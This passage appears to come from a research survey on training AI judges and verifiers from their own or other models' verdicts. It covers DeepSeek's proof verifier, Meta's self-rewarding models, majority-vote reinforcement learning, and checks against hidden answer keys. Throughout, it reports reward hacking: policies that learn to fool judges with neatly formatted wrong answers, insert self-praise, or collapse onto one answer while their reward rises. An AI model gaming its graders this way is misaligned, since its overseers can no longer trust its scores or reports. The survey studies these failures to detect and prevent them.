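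The verifier's own grades are much weaker evidence, especially for comparing DeepSeek's model with its rivals. DeepSeek trained its policy to score well with this verifier, and nobody trained GPT-5 or Gemini to do so. The grades on the in-house problems were also majority votes of eight analyses. If each analysis finds a flaw with probability 0.2, at least five of the eight will find it only 1% of the time.

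### Do the automatic labels match the experts?

Shao and colleagues write that "quality checks" confirmed that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. They do not report how often the two agreed or how many proofs they checked.

The competition results give the automatic labels some indirect support. Experts judged that the model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, and all 20 solutions had passed all 64 analyses. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. So the final verifier worked well on the best proofs from a long search. But the training labels came from an earlier version of the verifier and covered proofs that were more ordinary. DeepSeek also reports no comparison run that used expert labels in the last two rounds, so we can't tell from the medals how much the automatic labels contributed.

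*QED* (2026) reports similar evidence from a group of AI agents that write proofs for research problems. Its verifier, based on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts accepted all 17. That is encouraging, but even if one in ten of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, there would be about a one-in-six chance that 17 accepted proofs were all correct. The result also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

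Yang and colleagues tested automatic labels more directly. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. They sorted these proofs into batches by the source of the problem, the prompt and the model that wrote the proof. People checked a sample from each batch in up to three stages, and the required agreement rose from 75% to 90%.

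Only 18 of the 30 batches passed, and in those 18 the automatic labels agreed with people's judgments 94.3% of the time on average. Even unanimous verdicts were unreliable for some kinds of proof, and the researchers needed people to find out which. The checking took less than 100 hours, while labeling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200. DeepSeek could have published a similar audit with modest effort.

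Agreement with experts also needs a baseline, since experts disagree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators graded 48 solutions to US olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models achieved agreement this high. Experts should agree more often on DeepSeek's three-point scale, but probably not always.

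### What other developers did next

DeepSeek reused the data and reward method for an experimental model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it reached the gold-medal threshold at IMO 2025 and CMO 2025. The company then applied a related idea to tasks outside mathematics that are hard to check. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself acts as the judge, using written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. The developers say that this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". (Other researchers have gone further and trained judges to rank their own judgments without any expert labels.)

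In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) returned to a frozen judge. They describe DeepSeek's method as expensive and hard to reproduce, partly because it needs human judgments at several stages. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. A frozen 20-billion-parameter model then graded the policy's proofs, using a detailed marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. The policy reached 40% on IMO-ProofBench, or 57% when it could revise its work at length. Marking schemes make the judge's task easier, but each problem needs its own, which is difficult to write if nobody has solved the problem.

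Kong and colleagues kept using expert labels for training and repeated the verifier's analysis only when grading. They trained the verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, then accepted a proof only if eight separate analyses all approved it. Requiring all eight approvals raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

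### Formal proof as a label

Repeated checks by one model can't reveal a flaw that the model always misses. A proof assistant, such as Lean, could reveal it. This kind of program checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows from the rules. Its verdict doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, so it is an unusually reliable source of ground truth. Developers can also get a verdict on each step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the policy writes formal proofs and loses reward for individual steps that fail. However, a valid proof still counts as a failure if it takes more than 15 seconds to check.

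DeepSeek's policy writes in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. To get labels for such proofs, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, asked Claude models to prove theorems one sentence at a time and to write a matching Lean step for each sentence. The models never saw Lean's output, so they couldn't correct their errors. The researchers labelled the sentences before the first failed Lean step "correct", and the sentence matching that step and all later ones "incorrect". This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and no human labelling.

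Like the answer-checking program Math-Verify, Lean was more reliable when it accepted something than when it rejected it. Another Claude model reviewed a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Often the mathematics was fine and the model had made a mistake in the Lean code. The researchers removed the types of failure that usually came from the code. In the two largest types they kept, the reviewer still considered 26 of 60 rejected steps sound.

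The labels were useful despite this noise. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them caught errors better on four of five benchmarks than one trained the same way on human labels of steps in ordinary maths solutions. On olympiad-level proofs, its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 57.0%. The human-labelled data contained no open-ended proofs, so part of the advantage may come from training on proofs. A third copy of the model, trained only to solve problems, got much better at solving them but no better at judging proofs. This supports the earlier evidence from S2J that skill at solving doesn't guarantee skill at judging.

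Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues made their labels before training began. In a method like DeepSeek's, developers could also use Lean during training, on a sample of the proofs that had passed every analysis, since any flawed proofs the verifier had wrongly accepted would be in that group. A model would translate each sampled proof into Lean, and experts would read the ones that failed Lean's check. Most failures would probably come from bad translations, but the experts would still have far fewer proofs to read than if they labelled everything.

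The translation into Lean has to follow the original proof closely. Otherwise, a capable translator might fill a gap in the argument. Lean would then confirm only that the theorem is true, which is already known for a competition problem, and the flawed proof would keep its label of 1. The system in *FaithSieve* (2026) scores how faithfully each formal statement matches the informal one before using the result to locate errors.

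## A judge trained on its own verdicts: Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding models

DeepSeek's verifier could label proofs by itself only after learning from mathematicians' scores. Two projects at Meta in 2024 used much less human help. They gave a language model a few thousand examples based on human data, then trained it on its own verdicts.

### One model that answers and judges

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as both policy and judge. The model first trained on 3,200 prompts with answers written by people. To learn judging, it trained on 1,630 judgments that a model had written. The researchers kept a judgment only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

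Each round of self-rewarding then had five steps.

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It scored each answer three times, from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a pair.
5. The model trained to make the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

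Nothing in these steps trains judging directly. The judge changes only because it shares its weights with the policy.

On AlpacaEval 2, an 805-prompt benchmark graded by GPT-4, the model at first won 9.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. One round of self-rewarding raised this to 15.4% and a second to 20.4%. Over the same rounds, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. But most of the judge's improvement came from human data. Agreement was 65.1% without the 1,630 judging examples, so those examples added 13.6 points and the two rounds of self-rewarding added 3.0. The test set had 541 answers, so part of the 3.0-point gain could be chance.

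The answers also more than doubled in length, and graders often favour long answers. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Another company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round of training, so the process didn't rely only on the model's own verdicts. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and expected the gains to level off.

### A third role

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, thought that self-rewarding would stall because it never trains the model to judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, which compares the model's own judgments. The meta-judge was the same model with a different prompt, whereas DeepSeek later used experts' ratings to train its meta-verifier for a similar job.

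They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained it on the judging examples from the first project. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times. As before, they used the average scores to choose pairs of answers. When several answers had similar scores, they chose the shortest as the better one, which kept answers from growing longer.

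1. For each prompt, they picked the answer whose eleven scores varied most.
2. The model compared the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and chose the more accurate one.
3. A program turned the wins into a rating for each judgment, much as chess players get ratings from their games.
4. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings formed a pair, and the model trained on it alongside the pairs of answers.

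The table shows the results in percent. The win rate is again against GPT-4 Turbo, now with a correction for length.

| Stage | Win rate | Judge's agreement with GPT-4 | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9 | 56.0 | 62.8 |
| After the judging examples | 25.5 | 51.5 | 63.2 |
| Round 1 | 27.9 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| Round 2 | 32.7 | 55.1 | 66.6 |
| Round 3 | 35.5 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
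| Round 4 | 39.4 | 57.4 | 63.0 |

The answers improved in every round, but the judge's agreement with people peaked in round 2 and then fell almost to its starting point. Its agreement with GPT-4 ended less than two percentage points above the original model's, a gain of two or three pairs out of the 170 in the test.

The researchers also ran self-rewarding with the same length control but without training the judge. That model's win rate rose by 3.5 points in round 2, 4.5 in round 3 and only 0.6 in round 4, ending at 35.5%. Training the judge may therefore have improved the answers. In another test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. The trained judge was five to seven points ahead in the first two rounds, but by round 4 the two judges were level (64.5% and 64.4%).

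The meta-judge's own biases probably explain part of this. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time by round 2, so its labels mostly taught the judge to give high scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to separate good answers from better ones. When two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge increasingly chose whichever came first. In rounds 3 and 4, the researchers trained only on pairs of answers.

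### What followed

Later projects brought back outside labels or looked for better ways to combine a model's own judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes one project that tried three ways to choose the better of two judgments: known correct scores, a meta-judge, and a majority vote among the model's judgments. The paper concludes that language models judging each other's judgments mostly check internal consistency rather than truth. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method today is reinforcement learning that rewards a judge for matching a trusted label.

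Training on a model's own answers has become common for policies. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. Most of the careful research on labels a model makes for itself concerns this method. Much of that research also applies to judges, since a verdict answers a yes-or-no question.

### Labels drawn from the judge's own probabilities

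Suppose a judge accepts an answer with probability p, and we draw the label at random from that probability. The label y is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Under the cross-entropy loss, an update moves the judge's raw score (the number that the function σ turns into p) in proportion to y − p. The average movement is

p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (0 − p) = 0

Wang's judge scored the wrong answer of 31 pictures at 0.82. In 82% of draws, the label is 1 and pushes the score up by 0.18. In the other 18%, the label is 0 and pushes it down by 0.82. These pushes cancel on average, as they would if the answer were right. Each update still moves the judge a little, so it can drift at random, but it has no tendency to become more accurate.

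The cancellation depends on the loss. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning in which an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it. Suppose a judge accepts an answer 60% of the time. "Accept" then gets a reward of 0.6 and "reject" gets 0.4, and the average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Relative to that average, accepting has an advantage of +0.08 and rejecting has −0.12, so the judge learns to accept more often. The votes contain the same information as before, but training on them with this loss strengthens whichever verdict the judge already favours.

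### Majority votes

A majority vote has the same effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied a policy that earns a reward for giving its own majority answer. Let m be the probability of that answer. If training fully optimises the reward while a penalty holds the policy near its previous version, the new probability is

m′ = c · m / (c · m + 1 − m)

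where c is greater than 1 and grows as the penalty gets weaker. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by c. With c = 2, an answer that starts at 60% goes to 75%, 86% and 92%. Real updates cover only part of this distance each time, but He and colleagues prove that the policy still converges on its first majority answer, provided that the majority never changes along the way. Correctness doesn't appear in the formula.

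For a judge, what matters is how often the majority is right. If each verdict on an answer is right with probability q, the majority of nine independent verdicts is right with probability

Σ C(9, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(9−k), summed from k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine verdicts are right.

| Chance that one verdict is right | Chance that the majority of nine is right |
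|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 98% |

If a judge is right 60% of the time on every answer, its majority labels would be right 73% of the time, and training on them would improve it. But a judge could also average 60% by being right 80% of the time on half the answers and 40% on the other half. Its majority labels would then be right 98% and 27% of the time, or about 62% overall, so nearly all the benefit would disappear. If training continued until all its verdicts on each answer agreed, the judge would be right about the first half and wrong about the second, and its accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 50%.

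More votes make this worse, as they do when most human labellers are fooled, and more questions of the same kind don't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates chance errors in a small sample, which extra votes reduce, from a wrong underlying majority, which no amount of data corrects. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so they are most common where a judge most needs correcting.

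Developers can add a bonus for variety to keep a policy from settling on one answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus treating all answers alike leaves their order unchanged. It can keep the right answer among the samples, but it can't correct a wrong majority.

A more encouraging theorem comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that a self-rewarding model improves over repeated rounds and that the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially. But in their proof, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Progress means a lower value of

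κ = the average of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 25% on every question has κ = 4. If that probability is 90%, κ is about 1.1, even if all of those answers are wrong. The theorem guarantees only that the model will be confident in its answers, whether or not they are correct.

### Do the wrong labels cancel out?

The argument so far treats each question separately, but a model trains on many questions at once, and what it learns from one affects the others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) base a serious reply on this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They found that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. If the wrong labels all change the model in different directions, their effects largely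 cancel, while the effects of the right labels add up.

For five models answering mathematics questions, the average update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the average update from true labels, within the margin of error. Training also corrected some wrong majority answers. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems, and after 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would be expected from fresh sampling alone. True labels still worked better, raising the share of correct majority answers on the full 500-problem test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority labels.

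Errors don't cancel out when they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the true labels at random, the direction of the update hardly changed. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the update scored 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). When they instead flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, the update scored 0.29.

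Judges' errors are probably less likely to cancel out than a policy's. A policy can get a mathematics problem wrong in many different ways, but a judge that favors long or confident answers makes the same kind of mistake on every question. Meta-Rewarding's bias toward high scores was a shared error of this kind.

Policies can develop shared errors too. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own majority votes and ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose correct answer was "1".

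Votes from other models can help, because different models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 1.5 points on a mathematics test from its own majority votes, 4.5 from the consensus of other models and 5.5 from true labels. A 7-billion-parameter policy gained about as much from its own votes as from the other models', presumably because its majority votes were already mostly right.

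### When judging is easier than answering

Another reply is that a model may judge well even where it answers badly. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines several numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by doing the arithmetic. The policy's only reward was its own verdict on whether its solution worked.

Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the policy kept getting better at the puzzle. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without instruction training succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

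Self-made labels require a judge that starts out right more than half the time, which is more likely if judging is easier than answering. But judging has to be easier on the questions the judge now gets wrong. In Countdown, a program could have checked the answers. On other tasks the advantage is less dependable, since Sun and colleagues found that models can misjudge answers even to problems they can solve. An essay or a research plan may have no simple check.

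### Consistent falsehoods

A judge's verdicts on related questions contain more information than repeated verdicts on a single question. If a judge accepts both 31 and 41 as the answer to the same counting question, at least one verdict is wrong. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one preference is wrong. Training could reward verdicts that are consistent with each other.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) applied this idea to a model's internal activity. The method looks for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. The main part of its loss is

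[ p(statement) − (1 − p(negation)) ]²

A signal that gives "41 is prime" 0.9 and "41 is not prime" 0.1 has no loss, while one that gives both 0.9 has a loss of 0.64. A second term in the loss rules out the easy solution of giving every statement 0.5.

But a signal that gives the true statement 0.1 and the false one 0.9 also has no loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy this kind of consistency. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would also pass a consistency test, because it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

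Truth may still have an advantage if a model has already learned a lot about it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) starts with a model's own labels for a set of questions and removes contradictions. It then repeatedly relabels each part of the set with a model trained on the other parts, so that the labels come to predict one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and related methods have matched training on true labels. It attributes their success to pretraining, in which the model learned from a vast amount of human text. The method brings out that knowledge without adding to it, and does no better than chance when the concept isn't prominent in the model.

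A judge trained without labels may learn a more prominent concept than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the accuracy of most label-free methods on arithmetic problems fell by more than ten points when the researchers added cues for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In another test, the prompt asked for factual correctness, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than correctness.

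## Self-judging checked against a hidden answer key

A model that trains on its own verdicts may seem to improve when only the scores it gives its answers have changed. To check, researchers can keep an answer key out of training and use it only for measurement. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) did this with school arithmetic problems. A program compared each final answer with the known one, but the known answers never appeared in a prompt or affected a reward.

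### Acceptance without accuracy

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. It then trained to make accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. The judge shared the policy's weights, so it changed with every update, but it never received labels showing whether its verdicts were right.

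Qwen3-4B normally solves most of these problems. Zhou wanted a policy that often fails, as a model would on work near the limit of its ability. Zhou therefore switched off the policy's reasoning mode and made it answer in a short fixed format, which kept its accuracy at around 20%.

On 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

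The judge might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou froze the original judge and gave it the wrong answers from before and after training, using 128 of the test problems. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before, with a tidy layout and bad arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

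Chance also plays a part. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

### The gap and its ceiling

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false positive rate, and m the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge's acceptance rate is then

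p = a · (1 − m) + (1 − a) · f

Subtracting a gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

p − a = (1 − a) · f − a · m

The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts every wrong answer (f = 1) and rejects no correct one (m = 0). In one of Zhou's runs, f reached 0.906 and m was about 0.035. With an accuracy (a) of 0.20, the gap is 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.80.

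When Zhou let the model reason normally, its accuracy was 83.6% on a related set of problems, so the gap could not exceed 16.4 points. The gap was 8.6 points after training, even though the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a judge can spot errors, because the model may have made few errors.

No measurement could violate the bound, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap between it and the accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the accuracy. Zhou's discovery is how close to this bound training can push the gap. To estimate the danger before training, Zhou multiplies the judge's initial false positive rate by the policy's error rate. For the main experiment, this risk score is 0.65 × 0.79, or 0.51.

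### A panel with the same weakness

Zhou then asked other models, which had taken no part in the training, to judge the policy's wrong answers. The table shows the share of those answers that each model accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before the policy trained | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
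| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did. If their mistakes had been independent, it would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48%, of the wrong answers after training. It accepted 55%, almost as many as the 57% that Llama accepted alone. Evidently the judges favored some of the same features in answers, and the policy had learned to produce them.

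Using the panel as the source of the reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three members accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Answering before judging

The judge still had a false positive rate of 71.9% when told to solve the problem itself and reject when unsure. Zhou then let the judge see the policy's answer but made it write down its own before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted on a test of 128 problems. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, did equally well on the full test set and accepted 97% of correct answers.

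Zhou concludes that seeing an answer sways a judge that hasn't yet committed to its own. That is plausible, but the judge may also have needed more tokens to reason. The ordinary judge's reply was limited to 256 tokens, and its format put the score before the explanation. In the Gemma experiment, the model that solved problems without seeing the policy's answer could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

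The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Let s be the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. If the judge answers independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, which can't happen more often than it makes any mistake:

false positive rate ≤ 1 − s

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, giving a ceiling of 7%. For a judge that solves 30%, the ceiling is 70%, which guarantees little. A weak judge also rejects correct answers to every problem it can't solve, so the policy gets no reward where it outperforms the judge.

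Zhou saw this limit in programming. Judges picked the best of 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and hidden tests checked the picks. Without training, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters accepted its picks 59 percentage points more often than they passed the tests. When it committed to its own solution first, the gap grew slightly, to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, committing first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

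Zhou also used the blind solver's verdicts as the training reward. In three runs, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat over two short rounds of training.

A judge that answers the question before grading in effect writes its own answer key. This worked on school arithmetic because the judge could solve problems that the policy couldn't solve with its reasoning suppressed. On problems at the real limit of a model's ability, the judge and policy may make the same mistake, and the judge will then accept the wrong answer, much as a majority vote does when most of the votes share an error. The method also needs answers that can be compared, so it doesn't extend easily to essays.

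### One prompt in a hundred

Where the judge can't produce a reliable key, developers have to supply some true answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, studied how few are enough. They trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school arithmetic, this time letting it reason. After each solution, they asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. In the main version, the judge was the policy with its current weights, so the judge also changed throughout the run, although it received no labels for its verdicts.

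Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching a run that used the answer key. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing judge. But accuracy fell sharply when Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after it had levelled off, even as the reward continued to rise.

In one problem from this stage, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs an $18 order for free delivery. The solution gives the answer as 12 before any working, puts the order total at $18, and then calculates 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Other solutions contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the policy's own verdict with those of three frozen models did not prevent the collapse.

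Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer for some prompts, so it only had to compare two numbers. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined slightly when they did it for 1%.

It is surprising that 1% was enough, since each update used 96 prompts and only about one of them, on average, came with a known answer. The logarithmic reward may explain this, though the researchers did not test it. Suppose that, without the known answer, the judge gives two solutions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. Their rewards are −0.01 and −0.11, a difference of about 0.1. If the judge can see the known answer, it might give 0.99 to a correct solution and 0.001 to a wrong one, for rewards of −0.01 and −6.91. Rentschler and Roberts did not rescale rewards within each group, so the second difference would push the policy about 70 times as hard. With plain yes-or-no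 rewards, the labelled prompts would have no extra weight, and developers might need more of them.

It can also matter which prompts get the true answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on majority votes, with no judge, and replaced a limited number of the votes with true labels. Training still collapsed when they chose the replacements at random. It improved most when they corrected the votes that most distorted the policy's advantages. Finding those votes requires the true labels, so their practical method predicts which votes to check and gets true labels for 20% of the problems.

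Developers also supplement the judge with rule-based checks against ground truth. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy that learned to impress a judge by inserting praise for itself into its output. The remedy was to let a simple program determine part of the reward, because the judge's biases can't affect that part.

### A few labels at the start

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used true labels only at the beginning. One model learns both to solve science questions and to write strategies for checking solutions. A much larger frozen model, with 235 billion parameters, applies each strategy to each solution and reports whether the solution passes.

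In one chemistry problem, a solution gave the number of plates needed in a distillation column as six, but the correct number was seven. A judging strategy based only on whether the steps were plausible accepted the solution, while one that involved recalculating the column stage by stage rejected it.

The first stage uses 4,000 questions with known answers. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A strategy's reward is the share of wrong solutions it rejects, but this becomes negative if the strategy also rejects a correct one. Suppose there are three correct solutions and five wrong ones. A strategy that accepts all three correct solutions and rejects four of the five wrong ones gets +0.8. If it also rejects one of the correct solutions, it gets −0.8. A strategy that accepts every solution gets 0.

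The second stage uses 18,000 or 30,000 questions without answers. A solution's reward is now the share of strategies it passes, and solutions that pass at least 80% of them count as correct when the strategies are scored. The full method adds a bonus for strategies that differ from each other, because the model otherwise tends to write many versions of the same trivial check.

The researchers also skipped the first stage to see whether the labels mattered. The table shows accuracy in percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. The middle two rows use the simpler reward without the bonus, so they differ only in whether they include the labelled stage.

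| Training | Graduate-level science | Broad knowledge test | Undergraduate physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 63.2 | 31.8 |
| Unlabelled questions only | 58.1 | 63.0 | 31.6 |
| 4,000 labelled questions, then unlabelled | 63.1 | 63.3 | 32.1 |
| The same with the bonus for variety | 64.1 | 63.5 | 32.5 |

Without labels, the model ended up slightly worse than it began on all three tests. The science test has 198 questions, so the five-point difference is ten questions, and the other two differences are half a point or less. A version with only 400 labelled questions also finished slightly ahead of the untrained model.

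The model's skill as a judge barely changed. The version trained on 30,000 unlabelled questions scored 76.1% on a benchmark of difficult verification cases, up from 75.2% before training. The large frozen model may therefore account for much of the system's performance. When the policy applied its own strategies instead, its score on the science test fell to 59.6%.

The labels stop after the first stage, so if the strategies later start to pass a new kind of wrong solution, nothing outside the models will reveal it.

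### A judge that stayed honest for 100 steps

Agnihotri and Kapoor got a much better result from a frozen judge that never saw the answers. Training against it raised a small policy's accuracy by nearly five points, as much as training against the answer key did. A control run with random rewards gained only 0.65 points, so the improvement came from the judge's verdicts.

This judge writes nothing. It reads the problem and the solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". A formula then adjusts the probability p:

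r = σ( 1.04 · log[p / (1 − p)] − 0.56 )

Calibration converts a raw probability of 50% into a reward of 0.36, and 90% into 0.85. The calibration used labelled answers that other models had written, so this method does use some ground truth, but only before the run.

They also had a program check each of the 25,600 training answers against a hidden answer key, without affecting the reward. Throughout the 100 steps, the average reward stayed four to six points below the true accuracy. By contrast, Zhou's judge ended up more than 70 points above true accuracy.

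### Would a longer run have failed?

This run lasted only one hundred steps, and Rentschler and Roberts's run would also have looked like a success if they had stopped it early. The difference in training length could therefore explain why their policy collapsed and this one didn't.

It can't explain Zhou's result. Zhou's policy learned to fool its judge from about 1,000 answers, in two rounds of at most 96 updates each. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy trained on about 25 times as many answers and didn't learn to fool its judge.

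The policy's accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference either. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 50 steps on problems where only 17% of the policy's answers were correct, which left as much room for a gap as in Zhou's experiment. The judge was overconfident on these problems, but the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10%. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training began. By Zhou's formula, the risk score is about 0.08 here, compared with 0.51 in Zhou's experiment. The judge's initial quality seems to matter more than the number of steps, at least over runs this short.

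Freezing the judge doesn't seem decisive either. Agnihotri and Kapoor froze theirs, while the other two experiments let the judge change with the policy. But Zhou's policy also fooled the frozen original judge, and Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between frozen and changing judges.

Still, an accurate judge may only delay exploitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against frozen judges for 300 steps. They found that exploitation starts sooner the more often the policy produces a flaw and the judge accepts it. A rare flaw could therefore go unnoticed for 100 steps and spread later.

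Runs that reward a policy for agreeing with itself often fail late. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that improved at first on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps of training on majority votes. In their study of such rewards, He and colleagues found that every method eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) reports that collapse is more likely with many training problems and less likely if the model starts out confident.

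In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, policies trained against separate judges that reason before scoring improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, as scored by a stronger language model. Given Zhou's results, a sudden rise in such scores could mean either better answers or a trick that works on both the training judge and the stronger model.

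A hidden answer key could distinguish the two. Agnihotri and Kapoor's program already records whether each training answer is correct, so they could test their judge by extending the run to 1,000 steps and checking whether the reward ever rises above the accuracy.

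## Debate outcomes as training labels

Zhou's judge read wrong answers with no one to point out the bad arithmetic, whereas debate training adds an opponent that earns a reward for pointing out such errors. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training AI models to argue with each other while a human decides who wins. In recent experiments, the judge is usually another language model. Its verdict is the reward, so training makes winning arguments more likely and losing ones less likely.

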